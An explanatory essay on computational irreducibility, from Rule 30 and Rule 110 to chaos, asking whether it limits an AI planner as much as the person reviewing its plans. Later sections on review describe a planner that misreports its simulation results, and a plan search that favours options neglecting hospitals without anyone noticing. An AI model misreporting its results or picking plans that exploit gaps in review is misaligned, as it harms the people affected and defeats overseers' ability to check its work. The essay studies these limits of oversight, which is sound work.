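# Does computational irreducibility limit an AI planner as much as its human reviewer?

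## What computational irreducibility is and why it matters for reviewing plans

A process is computationally irreducible if no method can compute its later states in substantially fewer steps than the process itself takes. The physicist and software developer Stephen Wolfram introduced the idea in the 1980s. In the mathematical sciences, a good enough model has usually let scientists predict an outcome without working through every intermediate step. Astronomers, for example, can calculate the date of an eclipse in advance. But the only way to learn how an irreducible process turns out is to run it, or a copy of it, step by step.

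The idea matters for AI safety when a human reviewer, perhaps with machine help, must approve or reject a plan that an AI planner has chosen for its expected consequences. If the consequences of plans are irreducible, no summary will let the reviewer foresee them. But the same limit seems to apply to the planner. If only a full simulation reveals the consequences, how could the planner use them to choose a plan? And if the planner does have a working predictive model (whatever it uses to predict a plan's consequences, such as an explicit simulator or the trained weights of a network), must that model be simple enough for a human to hold in mind?

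Much of the answer depends on exactly what irreducibility is and how much of it anyone has proved. Both are easier to see in a toy model than in an economy.

### Rule 30

The toy is a cellular automaton: a row of cells, each black (1) or white (0), and a fixed rule that produces the next row from the current one. In the simplest kind, the colour of a new cell depends on three cells in the row above, namely the one directly above it and that cell's left and right neighbours. Three cells can have eight colour combinations, so a rule is a table with eight entries, and there are 256 possible tables. This is the one that Wolfram numbered 30:

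| Three cells above | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New cell | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The bottom line, 00011110, is 30 in binary, which is where the number comes from.

Start with one black cell in an endless white row. In the next row, only three cells have the black one among the three above them. They look up 001, 010 and 100, and the table makes all of them black. For row 2 the lookups, from left to right, are 001, 011, 111, 110 and 100, which give 1, 1, 0, 0, 1. Two more rounds of the same clerical work give this:

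```
row 0          1
row 1        1 1 1
row 2      1 1 0 0 1
row 3    1 1 0 1 1 1 1
row 4  1 1 0 0 1 0 0 0 1
```

After a few hundred rows of Rule 30, the left side of the triangle has settled into stripes and much of the rest looks like noise. The centre column, which begins 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, looks like a series of coin tosses. Wolfram (2019), in *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes*, offered $30,000 for the answers to three questions about that column: whether it ever starts to repeat, whether black and white turn up equally often in the long run, and whether finding its nth cell takes at least on the order of n steps. Running the rule takes about n² cell updates, or about a million for the thousandth cell. Wolfram had a billion cells of the column and tried statistical tests and neural networks, but found nothing that helped.

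So the whole rule is eight bits long, and nobody knows a fast way to its distant rows.

A very similar rule shows what a fast way would look like. If p, q and r are the three cells above, rule 30 adds up p + q + r + qr and keeps the remainder after division by 2. Without the qr term, it becomes rule 150, whose pattern is nested. In the column just right of the pattern's centre, the nth cell is black if n written in binary ends in an odd number of zeros, and white otherwise. One billion ends in nine binary zeros, so the billionth cell is black. Working that out requires looking at only thirty binary digits, while running the rule would take something like a billion billion updates. This method is a shortcut in the sense used here, a way to learn something about a process's outcome with much less work than running the process.

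### Wolfram's claim

Wolfram thinks rule 30 is typical, and that most processes whose behaviour is not obviously simple are also irreducible. He bases this on a larger conjecture, the Principle of Computational Equivalence. In *A New Kind of Science* and an essay for the book's fifteenth anniversary, he treats every process as a computation, whether it happens in rows of cells, a hurricane or a brain. According to the principle, all computations above a very low threshold are equally sophisticated. Irreducibility is supposed to follow because, if rule 30's computation is as sophisticated as anything a mathematician's brain can do, the mathematician cannot predict its result in fewer steps than rule 30 takes.

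Wolfram concedes that the principle "might not be true," but he still draws large conclusions from it, some of which concern plans directly. He expects irreducibility in economics to limit what anyone can control globally, and irreducibility in biology to limit how well general-purpose therapies can work. *Endless Forms Most Beautiful and Most Wonderful* (Wolfram, 2026) also uses irreducibility in a theory of biological form.

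Some questions about an irreducible process can be answered with a shortcut. Wolfram calls an aspect of the process that allows one a pocket of reducibility. In rule 30, the second cell from the right-hand end goes 1, 0, 1, 0 in rows 1 to 4 above, and it keeps alternating. The three cells above it are always its own predecessor, the black cell at the edge and a white cell, and the table turns 110 into 0 and 010 into 1. The cell is therefore white in every even-numbered row, including row one trillion, and we can know this without computing the rows in between. Wolfram · Collatz · Mahler's *Rule 30*, a page from an independent project on the automaton, gives the general result that any line of cells running alongside the right edge cycles through a fixed pattern whose length is a power of 2. These periods grow with distance from the edge, and the 54th diagonal repeats only after 4,194,304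 rows. The centre cell of row t lies t diagonals in, so this pocket is useless for predicting the centre column, which is the one the prize money is for.

Some pockets of reducibility are much larger. Zwirn (2013) recounts in *Computational Irreducibility and Computational Analogy* that Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld found automata that look irreducible but become predictable under coarse-graining, which replaces the full description with a less detailed one.

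### A definition that holds up

"No shortcut" is hard to define precisely. In *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility*, the physicist Hervé Zwirn and the computer scientist Jean-Paul Delahaye (2011) consider several definitions that fail before settling on one.

The naive definition of irreducibility, that the only way to reach the nth state is to go through exactly the n − 1 states before it, is too strict. A program could compute every row of rule 30 with the colours swapped, then swap them back at the end. It would never visit the true earlier rows, so rule 30 would count as reducible even though the program saves no work.

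Defining computational irreducibility only as the absence of a method faster than simulation is too weak. The original intuition was that any method must pass through the system's earlier states to reach a later one. This implies that no method is faster, but a method could take as long as the simulation without computing those states.

Zwirn and Delahaye call a process irreducible, roughly, if any program that computes its nth state, for every n, must first produce approximations of all the earlier states, in order. An approximation is data from which a fixed helper program can quickly recover the true state. Quickly here means that the helper's time must become negligible compared with the average time the best simulation spends on each state. For rule 30, the best simulation takes about n² steps to compute n rows, or n steps per row, so the helper must take far fewer than n steps. Without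 that limit, the helper could do the whole simulation itself, and any data would count as an approximation. They prove from this definition that no program can beat the best simulation of an irreducible process by more than a constant factor.

The definition says "for every n" because, for a single n, the fastest program is always the one that just prints the answer. Irreducibility is therefore a property of an infinite family of questions, while the outcome of a particular plan is only one question. Anyone who already has that answer, say from an earlier run, can give it immediately.

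The definition allows for a constant factor because constant-factor speed-ups can't be ruled out. If a Turing machine, the standard idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on tapes, needs f(n) steps, the linear speed-up theorem guarantees another machine that does the same job in εf(n) + n steps, for any positive ε. (The new machine packs many old symbols into one new symbol and handles them together.) A definition that demanded "no faster at all" would therefore be useless, so irreducibility has to be about how the work grows with n. A planner that simulates a process at a thousand times its natural speed has found no shortcut in this sense, though it gets its answer a thousand times sooner. Zwirn (2023) argues similarly in *Explaining Emergence* that beings who could run a few thousand steps in their heads almost instantly would not share the human surprise at what an automaton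 does, but the process would be just as irreducible.

Theory does rule out a general accelerator, a program that could take any process and report its outcome much sooner than the process would reach it. The time hierarchy theorem shows that a machine given somewhat more time can always compute something new. For example, some functions can be computed in about n² log² n steps but not in about n². Zwirn and Delahaye derive from this that a universal Turing machine, one able to run any program, allows no speed-up beyond a factor of about log² n. But the theorem guarantees only that hard functions exist, not that rule 30 or an economy is one of them.

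### What is proved and what is conjectured

No function of interest has been proved irreducible under the formal definition. Zwirn and Delahaye end with a list of candidates that includes rule 30, rule 110, the factorial function and the nth prime, and they leave all of them open. Twelve years later, Zwirn still calls it an open problem to prove that even one irreducible function exists. The hierarchy theorem shows that some functions are slow to compute, but nobody has proved that computing any function requires going through all the earlier values, or near copies of them.

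Other writers treat it as settled that at least one rule is irreducible. Matthew Cook proved that rule 110, whose table reads 01101110, is universal, meaning that with the right starting row it can carry out any computation that any computer can. Israeli and Goldenfeld count it as irreducible for that reason. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) also concludes from rule 110's universality that computing one of its cells means simulating each step "without shortcuts".

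That inference is hasty, because universality is about what a system can compute when set up properly, not how fast it can do so. Wolfram notes in the prize announcement that universality leaves open how long any particular result will take. *The Mirage of Universality in Cellular Automata* (2021) gives examples of automata that can embed any computation but, under a standard assumption of complexity theory, cannot do so efficiently.

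Neary and Woods (2006), in *P-completeness of Cellular Automaton Rule 110*, give better evidence on rule 110. Cook's construction went through an intermediate system that was, as far as anyone then knew, exponentially slow, so rule 110 might have been universal only in a way too slow to be useful. Neary and Woods found an efficient route and proved that predicting t steps of rule 110 is P-complete. P is the class of problems that an ordinary computer can solve in a time that grows as some fixed power of the input's size, and a problem in P is P-complete if every other problem in P can be translated efficiently into it. *The complexity of small universal Turing machines* (Neary and Woods, 2011) explains what this implies for prediction. Unless P equals a smaller class called NC, which most researchers think false, rule 110 cannot be predicted in a time that grows only as a power of log t,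 even with a polynomial amount of hardware working in parallel.

The result also holds for systems other than rule 110. *Lattice Gas Prediction is P-complete* proves it for two grid models of fluids, and lists sandpiles and a standard model of magnets among the systems for which others had already proved it.

This limits shortcuts, but less than irreducibility would. It depends on P and NC being different. It rules out only enormous savings, so it would still allow a parallel method that took √t steps instead of t. It also concerns the worst case, which includes starting rows chosen to encode a difficult computation. Liu and colleagues qualify their own hypothesis in the same way, noting that a parallel method may cover most of the instances that come up in practice and that an approximate answer may be good enough.

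Their paper also applies these results to AI. A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, pushes its input through a fixed number of layers, so a single pass cannot solve the general case of problems that need ever longer chains of dependent steps (assuming, as nearly everyone does, that such problems exist within P). Letting the model write out intermediate steps removes that barrier, since every written step lengthens the chain. In the worst case, then, a planner whose predictive model consists of trained weights still has to carry out the steps somewhere.

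The case for irreducibility is weaker for rule 30 than for rule 110. Nobody has proved rule 30 universal, and it shows none of the modular structures that Cook used in his proof for rule 110. The relevant prize question is only whether computing the nth cell takes at least n steps, which is less than full irreducibility, since running the rule takes n² steps. Wolfram fully expects that somebody could get below n² by exploiting regularities in the pattern. A method that took n^1.5 steps would cut the work for the millionth cell a thousandfold, and the answer to the prize question could still be yes.

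All three prize problems were still open in October 2026, according to Wolfram · Collatz · Mahler, and no solution seems to have surfaced since. Their status is worth rechecking because AI systems settled several famous problems that autumn, including the Riemann hypothesis, as Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*. Humans have made partial progress on rule 30. Condrey (2026), in *Finite Configurations Cannot Generate a Constant Trace in Rule 30*, proved that if the starting row has a finite, nonzero number of black cells, no column ever becomes permanently black or permanently white. It is still unknown whether a column can end up alternating between black and white for ever. *Diagonal Periods and Newton Supports of Rules 30, 86 and 135* (2026) rules out some simple formulas for the centre column. A finite-state machine that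 generated the column by reading the binary digits of n, starting from the last digit, would need at least 8,191 states, whereas the trailing-zeros rule for rule 150 needs only a handful.

Rule 30's irreducibility is a conjecture, supported by forty years of failed attempts to disprove it. There is less evidence that economies, ecosystems and the other things plans act on are irreducible.

### Irreducibility, chaos and incompressibility

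People often use "unpredictable" for three different problems, and a reviewer would need a different kind of help with each. Irreducibility means that predicting the outcome takes too many steps. Chaos means that small errors in the starting data grow until the prediction is useless. Incompressibility means that something has no description much shorter than itself.

Rule 30 from one black cell has no chaos problem at all, because the starting data are known exactly. For chaos without irreducibility, take the logistic map, a textbook example in which each number x produces the next as 4x(1 − x). If the first number is written as sin²θ, the nth step after it is sin²(2ⁿθ), and that formula goes straight to step n without any of the steps between. What it needs is a very good value of θ. Any error doubles at every step, so a mistake in the tenth decimal place has ruined the prediction after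 a little over thirty steps. More computing power does nothing about that. (Zwirn and Delahaye do list this map as a candidate for irreducibility, but in a version that keeps a limited number of digits, and the formula does not track the rounding.)

The standard measure of a string's incompressibility is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. If a string has no regularity, that program is a print command followed by the whole string. Most strings are like this. Counting the possible short programs shows that fewer than one in a million strings can be shortened by more than 20 bits. A print program of this kind is long but runs fast, since it only has to copy. By contrast, the first billion cells of rule 30's centre column look random, yet a few lines of code containing the rule's eight-bit table will generate them all, though the code takes a long time to run.

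The physicist Charles Bennett defined the logical depth of a string as the time its shortest program takes to produce it. Zwirn and Delahaye considered defining irreducibility through depth but rejected the idea, because a process's state at each step may be a single bit, which cannot be deep. The difficulty must therefore lie in the sequence of states. Depth is still a useful reminder that a model's description length (the number of bits needed to write it down) and its running time (the number of steps needed to get a prediction) can vary independently.

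How a planner could choose by consequences is a question of running time. Whether its model must be small enough for a person to hold in mind is mostly a question of description length, and computers easily process many things that are far too long for anyone to read. Romero reports that the machine-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis runs to 17 million lines and that an attempt at a version for human readers passed 250,000 pages. In the table below, the long running times for the two automata are the shortest known, but nobody has proved that they are necessary.

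| Description | Running time | Example | What a person can do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | Short | The trailing-zeros formula for the column beside rule 150's centre | Read it and run it by hand |
| Short | Long | Rule 30, run to its billionth row | Read it, but not run it by hand |
| Long | Short | A large neural network that answers in seconds | Run it on a computer, but not read it |
| Long | Long | Rule 110, started from a random row of a million cells and run for a million steps | Neither read the starting row in any useful sense nor run the rule by hand |

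## The view that the limit falls on planner and reviewer alike

On one view, irreducibility is no special handicap for the reviewer, because the planner cannot have foreseen the consequences of its plan either. The argument has five steps:

1. To choose a plan by its consequences is to predict what each candidate would bring about and compare the predictions.
2. A prediction that arrives after the event is useless for choosing.
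3. Without a shortcut, predicting an outcome takes about as many steps as the process itself, so a planner that runs no faster than the world gets its answer too late.
4. Whatever the planner does choose by must therefore be something it could learn through a shortcut.
5. A shortcut is already a shorter account of what will happen, and the planner could share it with the reviewer.

Suppose a planner plays a game with the rule 30 cellular automaton. It chooses a row, somewhere beyond row one trillion, at which the automaton will stop, and it wins if the second cell from the right-hand end of that row is white. Any even-numbered row will do, and the planner can explain why in a sentence. If winning depends on the centre cell instead, no known shortcut helps, so the planner has no reason for its choice and therefore none to give the reviewer.

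An equal limit is less reassuring when the planner and the reviewer have different goals. If the planner is judged on the second cell while the reviewer worries about the centre one, the planner can still choose well by its own standard, even though neither can predict what the choice will do to the centre cell. Similarly, a planner that picks a pesticide for its effect on crop yields might be unable to predict its effect on nearby rivers.

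Some sensible choices don't require a simulation. A doctor may prescribe a drug because it worked in a trial, without any model of the patient's body. This shortcut works because patients resemble one another, and a reviewer can use it too by reading the same trial. A planner might also pick plans by habit or at random, but then it isn't predicting their results, so it has no foresight that the reviewer lacks.

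Wolfram's May 2025 essay *What If We Had Bigger Brains?* provides the most direct support for the last step. Wolfram says an abstraction is useful because it allows a summary that in effect jumps ahead without going through all the details. On this account, finding a shortcut is nearly the same as having something brief to say.

In *Can AI Solve Science?*, Wolfram argues that a predictor's cleverness cannot make up for the lack of a shortcut. To work out at once what a system reaches only step by step, the predictor would have to be "infinitely smarter" than the system. If his Principle of Computational Equivalence is right, an AI's computations are no more sophisticated than the system's, so no AI can systematically jump ahead.

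The word "systematically" allows exceptions, and Wolfram thinks there are infinitely many. He expects AI to help find new pockets of reducibility, but not enough to cover everything people want to know. One of his examples, a research programme to reverse ageing, is close to a plan in the sense used here. Researchers would have to string possible moves together until they reached the goal, and the number of steps needed may be irreducible.

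But the five-step argument applies to any planner that lacks a shortcut to the outcome in question, for whatever reason, so it doesn't depend on Wolfram's principle.

### The cost of searching

Irreducibility may even limit the planner more than the reviewer, because choosing among plans takes more computing than checking one. Suppose a planner compares 1,000 plans by simulating each for a trillion steps. At a billion steps a second, this takes about eleven and a half days. A reviewer with the same machine can re-run only the chosen plan's simulation, which takes less than seventeen minutes.

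The gap grows with the number of options. Twenty yes-or-no decisions make 1,048,576 possible plans. Simulating them all one after another would take the same machine 33 years, while the reviewer still needs seventeen minutes to simulate the one plan that was chosen.

The planner can avoid some duplicate work. Two plans that differ only in their last decision are identical up to that point, so the planner can simulate the shared part once. If the twenty decisions come at equal intervals, reusing shared parts this way cuts the 33 years to a little over three. To save much more, the planner would have to work out how other plans end from the simulation of one, which is possible only if a shortcut exists.

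Rule 150 has a shortcut of this kind. Because it lacks rule 30's qr term, the pattern from any starting row is the sum, modulo 2, of shifted copies of the pattern from one black cell. After one run from a single black cell, the pattern from any other starting row can therefore be found by addition alone. Search methods that improve a plan by small changes also depend on a regularity, since they work only if similar plans tend to have similar consequences, and a planner could report that regularity too.

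The reviewer's task is somewhat harder than this comparison suggests. Re-running the chosen plan shows what it leads to, but not whether the other 999 were worse. That may be enough to judge whether the plan is safe, but not whether it is the best available. The reviewer also needs the planner's simulator and starting data, and must be able to recognise a bad outcome in the output.

### A model smaller than its world

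A planner is part of the world it models, so its memory is smaller than that world and its model must leave things out. Each additional bit doubles the number of possible states. If the world has just ten more bits than the planner's memory, each memory state has to stand for 1,024 possible states of the world on average, and the planner cannot tell them apart.

Compression helps a planner only if its world has a short description. A small memory can hold a complete description of rule 30's first billion rows, but no scheme can compress every possible state in this way, and a planner can't choose which world it is in. Even a planner with a complete short description would still have to run it to find out what happens.

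The planner's own future decisions are also part of the world, so a complete simulation would have to contain the planner, the simulation it is running, and so on without end. In *Dual Computational Horizons*, Ganguly (2025) argues that an agent has only a partial model of its own reasoning and cannot in general work out how far ahead its predictions will stay accurate. Ganguly only sketches a proof, which combines Gödel's incompleteness theorems with chaos.

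Wolfram reaches a similar conclusion through an argument about language. He argues that brains compress the world into a finite set of concepts, and that irreducibility prevents any such set from giving a complete model. A bigger brain could hold more pockets of reducibility and so model the world more precisely, but its model would still be incomplete as long as the brain was finite.

An incomplete model can still predict well if the missing details make little difference to what it predicts. Coarse-graining works for the same reason. The argument from size therefore supports the claim that a successful planner relies on some reduced description of the world, and it requires no assumption about speed.

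### Limits from chaos

Other writers argue, without relying on irreducibility, that AI foresight is limited because even a planner with unlimited computing power would lack good enough starting data.

*Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023), a post for the research group AI Impacts, argues that chaos would limit the predictions of even a superintelligence whose computing power and memory were constrained only by the laws of physics. Its main example is the weather. Large simulations have become steadily better at forecasting the next few days, but after about ten days they do worse than a guess based on the location's historical climate.

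A companion piece, *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (Heninger, 2023), calculates such a limit for a simplified pinball table. A ball bounces without friction between three round disks, each with a radius R of 2 cm and separated by gaps L of at least 5 cm. Two possible paths run side by side towards a disk, a tiny distance d apart. They strike it at points where the directions of its surface differ by an angle of at least d/R. Reflection doubles that angle, so by the next disk the paths are at least 2Ld/R apart. Each bounce therefore multiplies a small error in the ball's position by at least 2L/R, which is 5 for the smallest gap.

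An initial error the width of an atom, 10⁻¹⁰ metres, grows to 2.4 cm after twelve bounces. That is more than the radius of a disk, so the ball might hit the next disk squarely or miss it. Quantum mechanics prevents anyone from preparing the ball much more precisely. More computing power would not help, since a straightedge and compass could trace the path if its starting point were exact.

Better measurement extends how far ahead one can predict, but slowly. If errors grow by a factor of e^λ at each step, an initial error ε reaches the largest tolerable error δ after roughly (1/λ) log(δ/ε) steps. Ganguly gives this formula with an additional constant. Because of the logarithm, each tenfold gain in precision adds the same number of steps. On Heninger's table, predictions from a camera accurate to a hundredth of a millimetre would fail after about five bounces. A camera 100,000 times as accurate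 would add only seven more.

Heninger and Johnson point out that the statistics of a chaotic system often remain predictable even when its particular movements do not, and that a superintelligence might be better than people at finding such patterns. But the statistics can also drift unpredictably or depend on exactly how the system started. Heninger and Johnson also think it likely that chaos in the brain makes some important aspects of human behaviour unpredictable, which would make people harder to manipulate, though they treat the extent of chaos in the brain as a whole as an open question.

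Planner and reviewer can face the same limit without being equally close to it. Heninger allows that a superintelligence might predict better than people eight bounces ahead, though not beyond twelve. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* accepts that chaos would limit an artificial superintelligence but denies that this would stop it from outsmarting humanity. The essayist Gwern similarly objects to the claim that AI will gain little because it faces the same complexity limits as humans. Gwern argues that this claim ignores additional resources, constant factors such as faster hardware, and the large returns that a small advantage in intelligence can bring.

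Heninger's example of professional pinball players gives some support to the view that planner and reviewer are equally limited. The players mostly avoid the chaotic part of the table by catching the ball with the flippers and aiming it at ramps that return it to them. This strategy relies partly on steering the ball rather than predicting its path, but anyone can understand it. If good plans generally keep to the predictable parts of the world, their rationale may often be easy to explain to a reviewer.

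### Long-term strategy

The computer scientists Barak and Edelman make a related case about long-term strategy in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*. They argue that even the best forecasts become less accurate the further ahead forecasters look, until they are no better than a simple rule of thumb, and that more intelligence doesn't help beyond that point. They call the real world "chaotic" in a loose sense, meaning mainly that small differences at the start can have large effects later.

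Barak and Edelman compare two ways AI might help run a company. An AI adviser recommends decisions and explains how each would improve something people can measure, such as market share. An AI chief executive pursues a long-term strategy with no compact explanation, much as a chess program might sacrifice its queen because of an enormous tree of moves and countermoves. The company's board would have to trust it blindly. They expect such an AI to have little advantage over a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers, because elaborate branching strategies work poorly in an unpredictable world. They do not claim that it is impossible.

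Learning such strategies by trial and error would also be hard. If the reward comes only at the end and every step carries some risk of a dead end, the chance of reaching it falls exponentially with the number of steps. With a 1 percent risk per step, only about one attempt in 23,000 would get through 1,000 steps. This adds to the searching that the planner has to do but the reviewer does not.

Barak and Edelman cite Swedish army entrance tests as evidence that intelligence matters less over long horizons. Men who went on to run companies with at least 250 employees had scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average, while future doctors had scored about 1.2 above. If processing information were the key to leadership, the authors would expect leaders to come from the top 0.1 percent.

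These figures are weak evidence about AI because they only compare people with one another, and companies may choose their bosses for many reasons besides foresight. A system that could read every document in a company might differ from all of these people by far more than they differ from one another. A reader also objects, in a comment below the essay, that an AI needs only one inscrutable strategy that works, whereas the essay's title implies that none would.

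### Missing data

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein also expects AI to be poor at some kinds of prediction, but he attributes this to missing data. *The AI Calculation Debate* (Sunstein 2024) argues that AI could not have predicted in 2006 that Barack Obama would win the presidency two years later, or in 2005 that Taylor Swift would become a worldwide sensation. Too many factors matter in such cases, and people influence one another. Sunstein says AI cannot predict a coin flip either. His essay *What AI Cannot Do, Not Now, Not Ever*, in the magazine Liberties, attributes this to missing information rather than randomness, since anyone who knew everything relevant to the flip could predict it.

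Sunstein's title refers to the Socialist Calculation Debate, a dispute over whether a central planner could run an economy. Ludwig von Mises argued in 1920 that without private ownership of the means of production, capital goods would have no genuine prices, so they could not be allocated efficiently. Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner replied in the 1930s that a planning board with enough information could set prices and production targets itself. Friedrich Hayek doubted that any board could gather that information. Sunstein thinks an AI planner would face the same problem.

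His evidence includes a prediction contest, which The Regulatory Review's *Taking AI Ignorance Seriously* describes in its summary of his paper. Some 160 teams applied machine learning to years of unusually rich data on families with unmarried parents, but their predictions of how those families would fare were only slightly better than chance. Still, Sunstein accepts that AI can sometimes forecast more accurately than people, and that it might give accurate probabilities even when it can't predict a particular outcome. He also grants that it might predict the most complex events if it could "know everything about everything."

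A lack of data limits the planner and the reviewer equally only when both lack the same data. A planner with access to the accounts of a million firms may know things that its reviewer does not. It could share the accounts, but the reviewer would still have to make sense of them.

Chaos and missing data limit how far ahead anyone can predict, but they do not support the last step of the parity argument, which is that a planner could explain what it predicts within that limit. Meteorologists, for example, can forecast the weather a few days ahead using a simulation that no one could work through by hand.

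### How short is the shorter account?

The parity argument is right that irreducibility alone cannot give a planner knowledge that its reviewer lacks. If no shortcut can predict a plan's consequences, the planner can have chosen the plan for those consequences only if it can simulate the process faster than it happens in the world.

But a shortcut can be much shorter than the process it replaces and still be too long for a person to use. A planner might replace a trillion steps with a billion, but a person checking one step a second would need about 32 years to follow them. The argument from size has the same weakness. A model with a trillion numerical weights is tiny compared with the world, but reading them at one a second would take nearly 32,000 years.

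A shortcut can even make the description longer. A stored table of the first billion cells of rule 30's centre column would give the colour of any one of them almost immediately, but it would take a billion bits to store. The parity argument includes an unsupported step from a short running time to a short description.

Chess programs, for example, examine only a minute fraction of the possible continuations, so they must be using shortcuts, but there may still be no compact explanation for a particular queen sacrifice. Barak and Edelman suggest that a complex system might be able to justify its reasoning to a much simpler verifier, because verification is generally easier than discovery. That would let the reviewer check the plan, but for a different reason than the parity argument gives, which assumes that the planner's shortcut is itself the explanation.

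A shortcut that the planner finds may not use human concepts. When a trained neural network exploits a regularity, Wolfram says, there is normally "no human-level narrative to how it works." He estimates that each human language has around 30,000 common words, while today's neural networks can easily contain millions of "emergent concepts," most of which correspond to no existing word. The planner could give the reviewer the whole shortcut, and it would predict well, but nobody could understand it.

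## The view that the planner can afford simulations the reviewer cannot

Irreducibility fixes how many steps a prediction takes, but not how long those steps take. The third step of the parity argument therefore covers only a planner that runs no faster than the world. A machine that computes the steps faster than they happen in the world can predict events without any shortcut, while a person working by hand cannot. So the planner might foresee consequences that the reviewer can't, even if all of them are irreducible.

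Computers have had this kind of advantage from the beginning. In *I Called Out a16z Partner (Martin Casado) for Downplaying AI Capabilities*, the podcaster Liron Shapira replays and disputes a 2024 interview with Martin Casado, a venture investor with a background in simulation. Casado recalls that rooms full of people once calculated ballistics tables by hand. ENIAC, an early electronic computer, did the work about 5,000 times faster. If a person needed ten hours to calculate one shell's path, a machine that fast would need about seven seconds, which might be less than the shell's flight time.

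### A supply network and a gram of water

Suppose a planner wants to reorganise a supply network. Its simulator contains a million agents, such as factories, warehouses and shops. Each agent updates its state once a minute, and each update takes 10,000 operations. A year has 525,600 minutes, so simulating a year takes about 5.3 × 10¹⁵ operations. A machine that does 10¹⁵ operations a second finishes in a little over five seconds. A person doing one operation a second would need 317 years to simulate the first minute.

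The machine has to go through all 525,600 rounds in order if each minute depends on the one before, though it can update all the agents at once within a round. If its speed comes from a million processors, one per agent, each doing a billion operations a second, every round takes ten microseconds. Another million processors would not speed up this run unless several processors could share the work of a single update, but they could simulate another plan at the same time.

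To follow one gram of water molecule by molecule, the planner would have to update about 3 × 10²² molecules at least 10¹² times each per simulated second. Even if each update took only one operation, far fewer than it really would, the machine from the first example would need about a trillion years to simulate one second. A billion machines, each a thousand times faster, would still need about a year. Storing the position and velocity of every molecule at one moment would take more than a trillion terabytes.

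A computer can easily simulate the supply network faster than the network runs, because lorries and purchasing departments are slow compared with electronics. Doing the same for water at the level of its molecules is harder, because the molecules are not slow and the computer would itself be made of molecules or something similar.

### How many plans fit

In general, a planner that simulates every option in full needs cN < S, where c is the number of operations per simulated second, N is the number of plans and S is the number of operations the machine does per second. Otherwise, the events it is simulating will happen before it finishes comparing the plans.

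In the supply network, c is about 1.7 × 10⁸ and S is 10¹⁵, so the planner can compare up to six million year-long plans in a year. It will usually need an answer much sooner, and in an hour it can simulate about 685 of them.

Six million sounds like plenty, but the number of possible plans doubles with every yes-or-no decision:

| Yes-or-no decisions | Possible plans | Time to simulate a year of each |
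|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 1.5 hours |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 64 days |
| 22 | 4,194,304 | 255 days |
| 23 | 8,388,608 | 1.4 years |
| 30 | 1,073,741,824 | 179 years |

A machine that runs six million times faster than the world can therefore explore 22 decisions exhaustively, and doubling its speed adds one more. Reusing simulations of the parts that plans share raises that number somewhat. Speed lets the planner foresee the outcome of each plan it simulates, but doesn't make it possible to simulate every plan.

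### Re-running the simulation

A reviewer with a copy of the simulator, the plan and the starting data can repeat the chosen run in the same five seconds. A machine a thousand times slower would need about an hour and a half, which is still manageable for a single plan. If the simulation uses random numbers, the planner has to supply those too, or the reviewer will get a different history.

Re-running is a form of review in its own right. It catches a planner that misreports its results. The reviewer can also run the simulator without the plan to see what would have happened anyway, or close a port halfway through the year to see whether the good outcome depended on luck. If tiny changes to the starting data produce very different years, the reviewer has learned that nobody should trust the details of any single run. (Where re-running costs too much, a proof that the machine ran the computation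 correctly may do instead.)

Once the reviewer has a comparable machine, irreducibility no longer limits the reviewer more than the planner. The remaining obstacle is the amount of output to review. A million agents updating 525,600 times produce about 5 × 10¹¹ records. At a hundred bytes each, the records would fit on a few hard drives, but a person reading one a second would need nearly 17,000 years to finish.

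### Knowing what to ask

A reviewer with a specific question can have a program search the records instead of reading them. For example, the reviewer may ask whether any hospital goes more than three days without insulin. A program that checks a billion records a second will answer that in about nine minutes, and the answer may be a list of a dozen hospitals with dates. The reviewer can understand the list, and reject the plan because of it, without understanding how the shortages came about.

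A reviewer who never thinks of insulin will not find the shortage, even though it is in the records. Asking for "anything unusual" is of limited help. A filter that flags only one record in a million still returns about half a million of them, which would take two months of uninterrupted reading at ten seconds each. The filter would also miss some problems. If the plan leaves every town with one supplier where it used to have two, each town's records may look normal until that supplier fails.

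Wolfram expects surprises of this sort to keep happening. In remarks quoted in *Steven Wolfram on AI Alignment*, he argues that because of irreducibility "there will always be an unexpected consequence," and that no fixed set of principles for constraining AIs will ever be enough. A fixed list of questions about a simulation has the same weakness. But an unexpected consequence may still be easy to find once the reviewer thinks to look for it, which takes imagination more than computing power.

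The planner hasn't read the records either. To compare plans, it may reduce each simulated year to a single number, such as the total cost of deliveries, so it can be as unaware of the insulin shortage as the reviewer is. The two are still not equally limited, because the planner needs to ask only one question, which it knew from the start, while the reviewer needs to ask every question whose answer might be a reason to reject the plan.

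The search can make this worse. If neglecting small hospitals saves money, the cheapest of four million plans is quite likely to neglect them. The planner can select such a plan without detecting the neglect or aiming for it.

Wolfram (2026), in *What's the Future for Pure Math Research in the Age of AI?*, divides the work in mathematics along similar lines. People tend to have read hundreds of papers, while AIs have in effect read millions and can easily try out huge numbers of combinations. Yet Wolfram holds that mathematics is great because of its questions, and that these come from human imagination. A reviewer shouldn't rely too heavily on this division. Machines can also propose questions, for instance by going through reports of past shortages, and a reviewer who relies only on human imagination will miss questions that people don't think to ask.

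### Faster minds

The planner might think fast as well as calculate fast. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines a speed superintelligence as a system that can do everything a human intellect can do, only much faster. Such a planner could read all of the simulation's output instead of only querying it. If it read one record per second of its own thinking time and ran a million times faster than a person, it would finish the whole simulated year in six days. Even if it ran only ten thousand times faster, it would have more than a year of thinking time for every hour the reviewer spends on the plan.

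Giving the reviewer a copy of the simulator would not close that gap, because in this case the reviewer lacks time to think. The reviewer could have another fast machine do the reading, but would then have to decide how far to trust its report.

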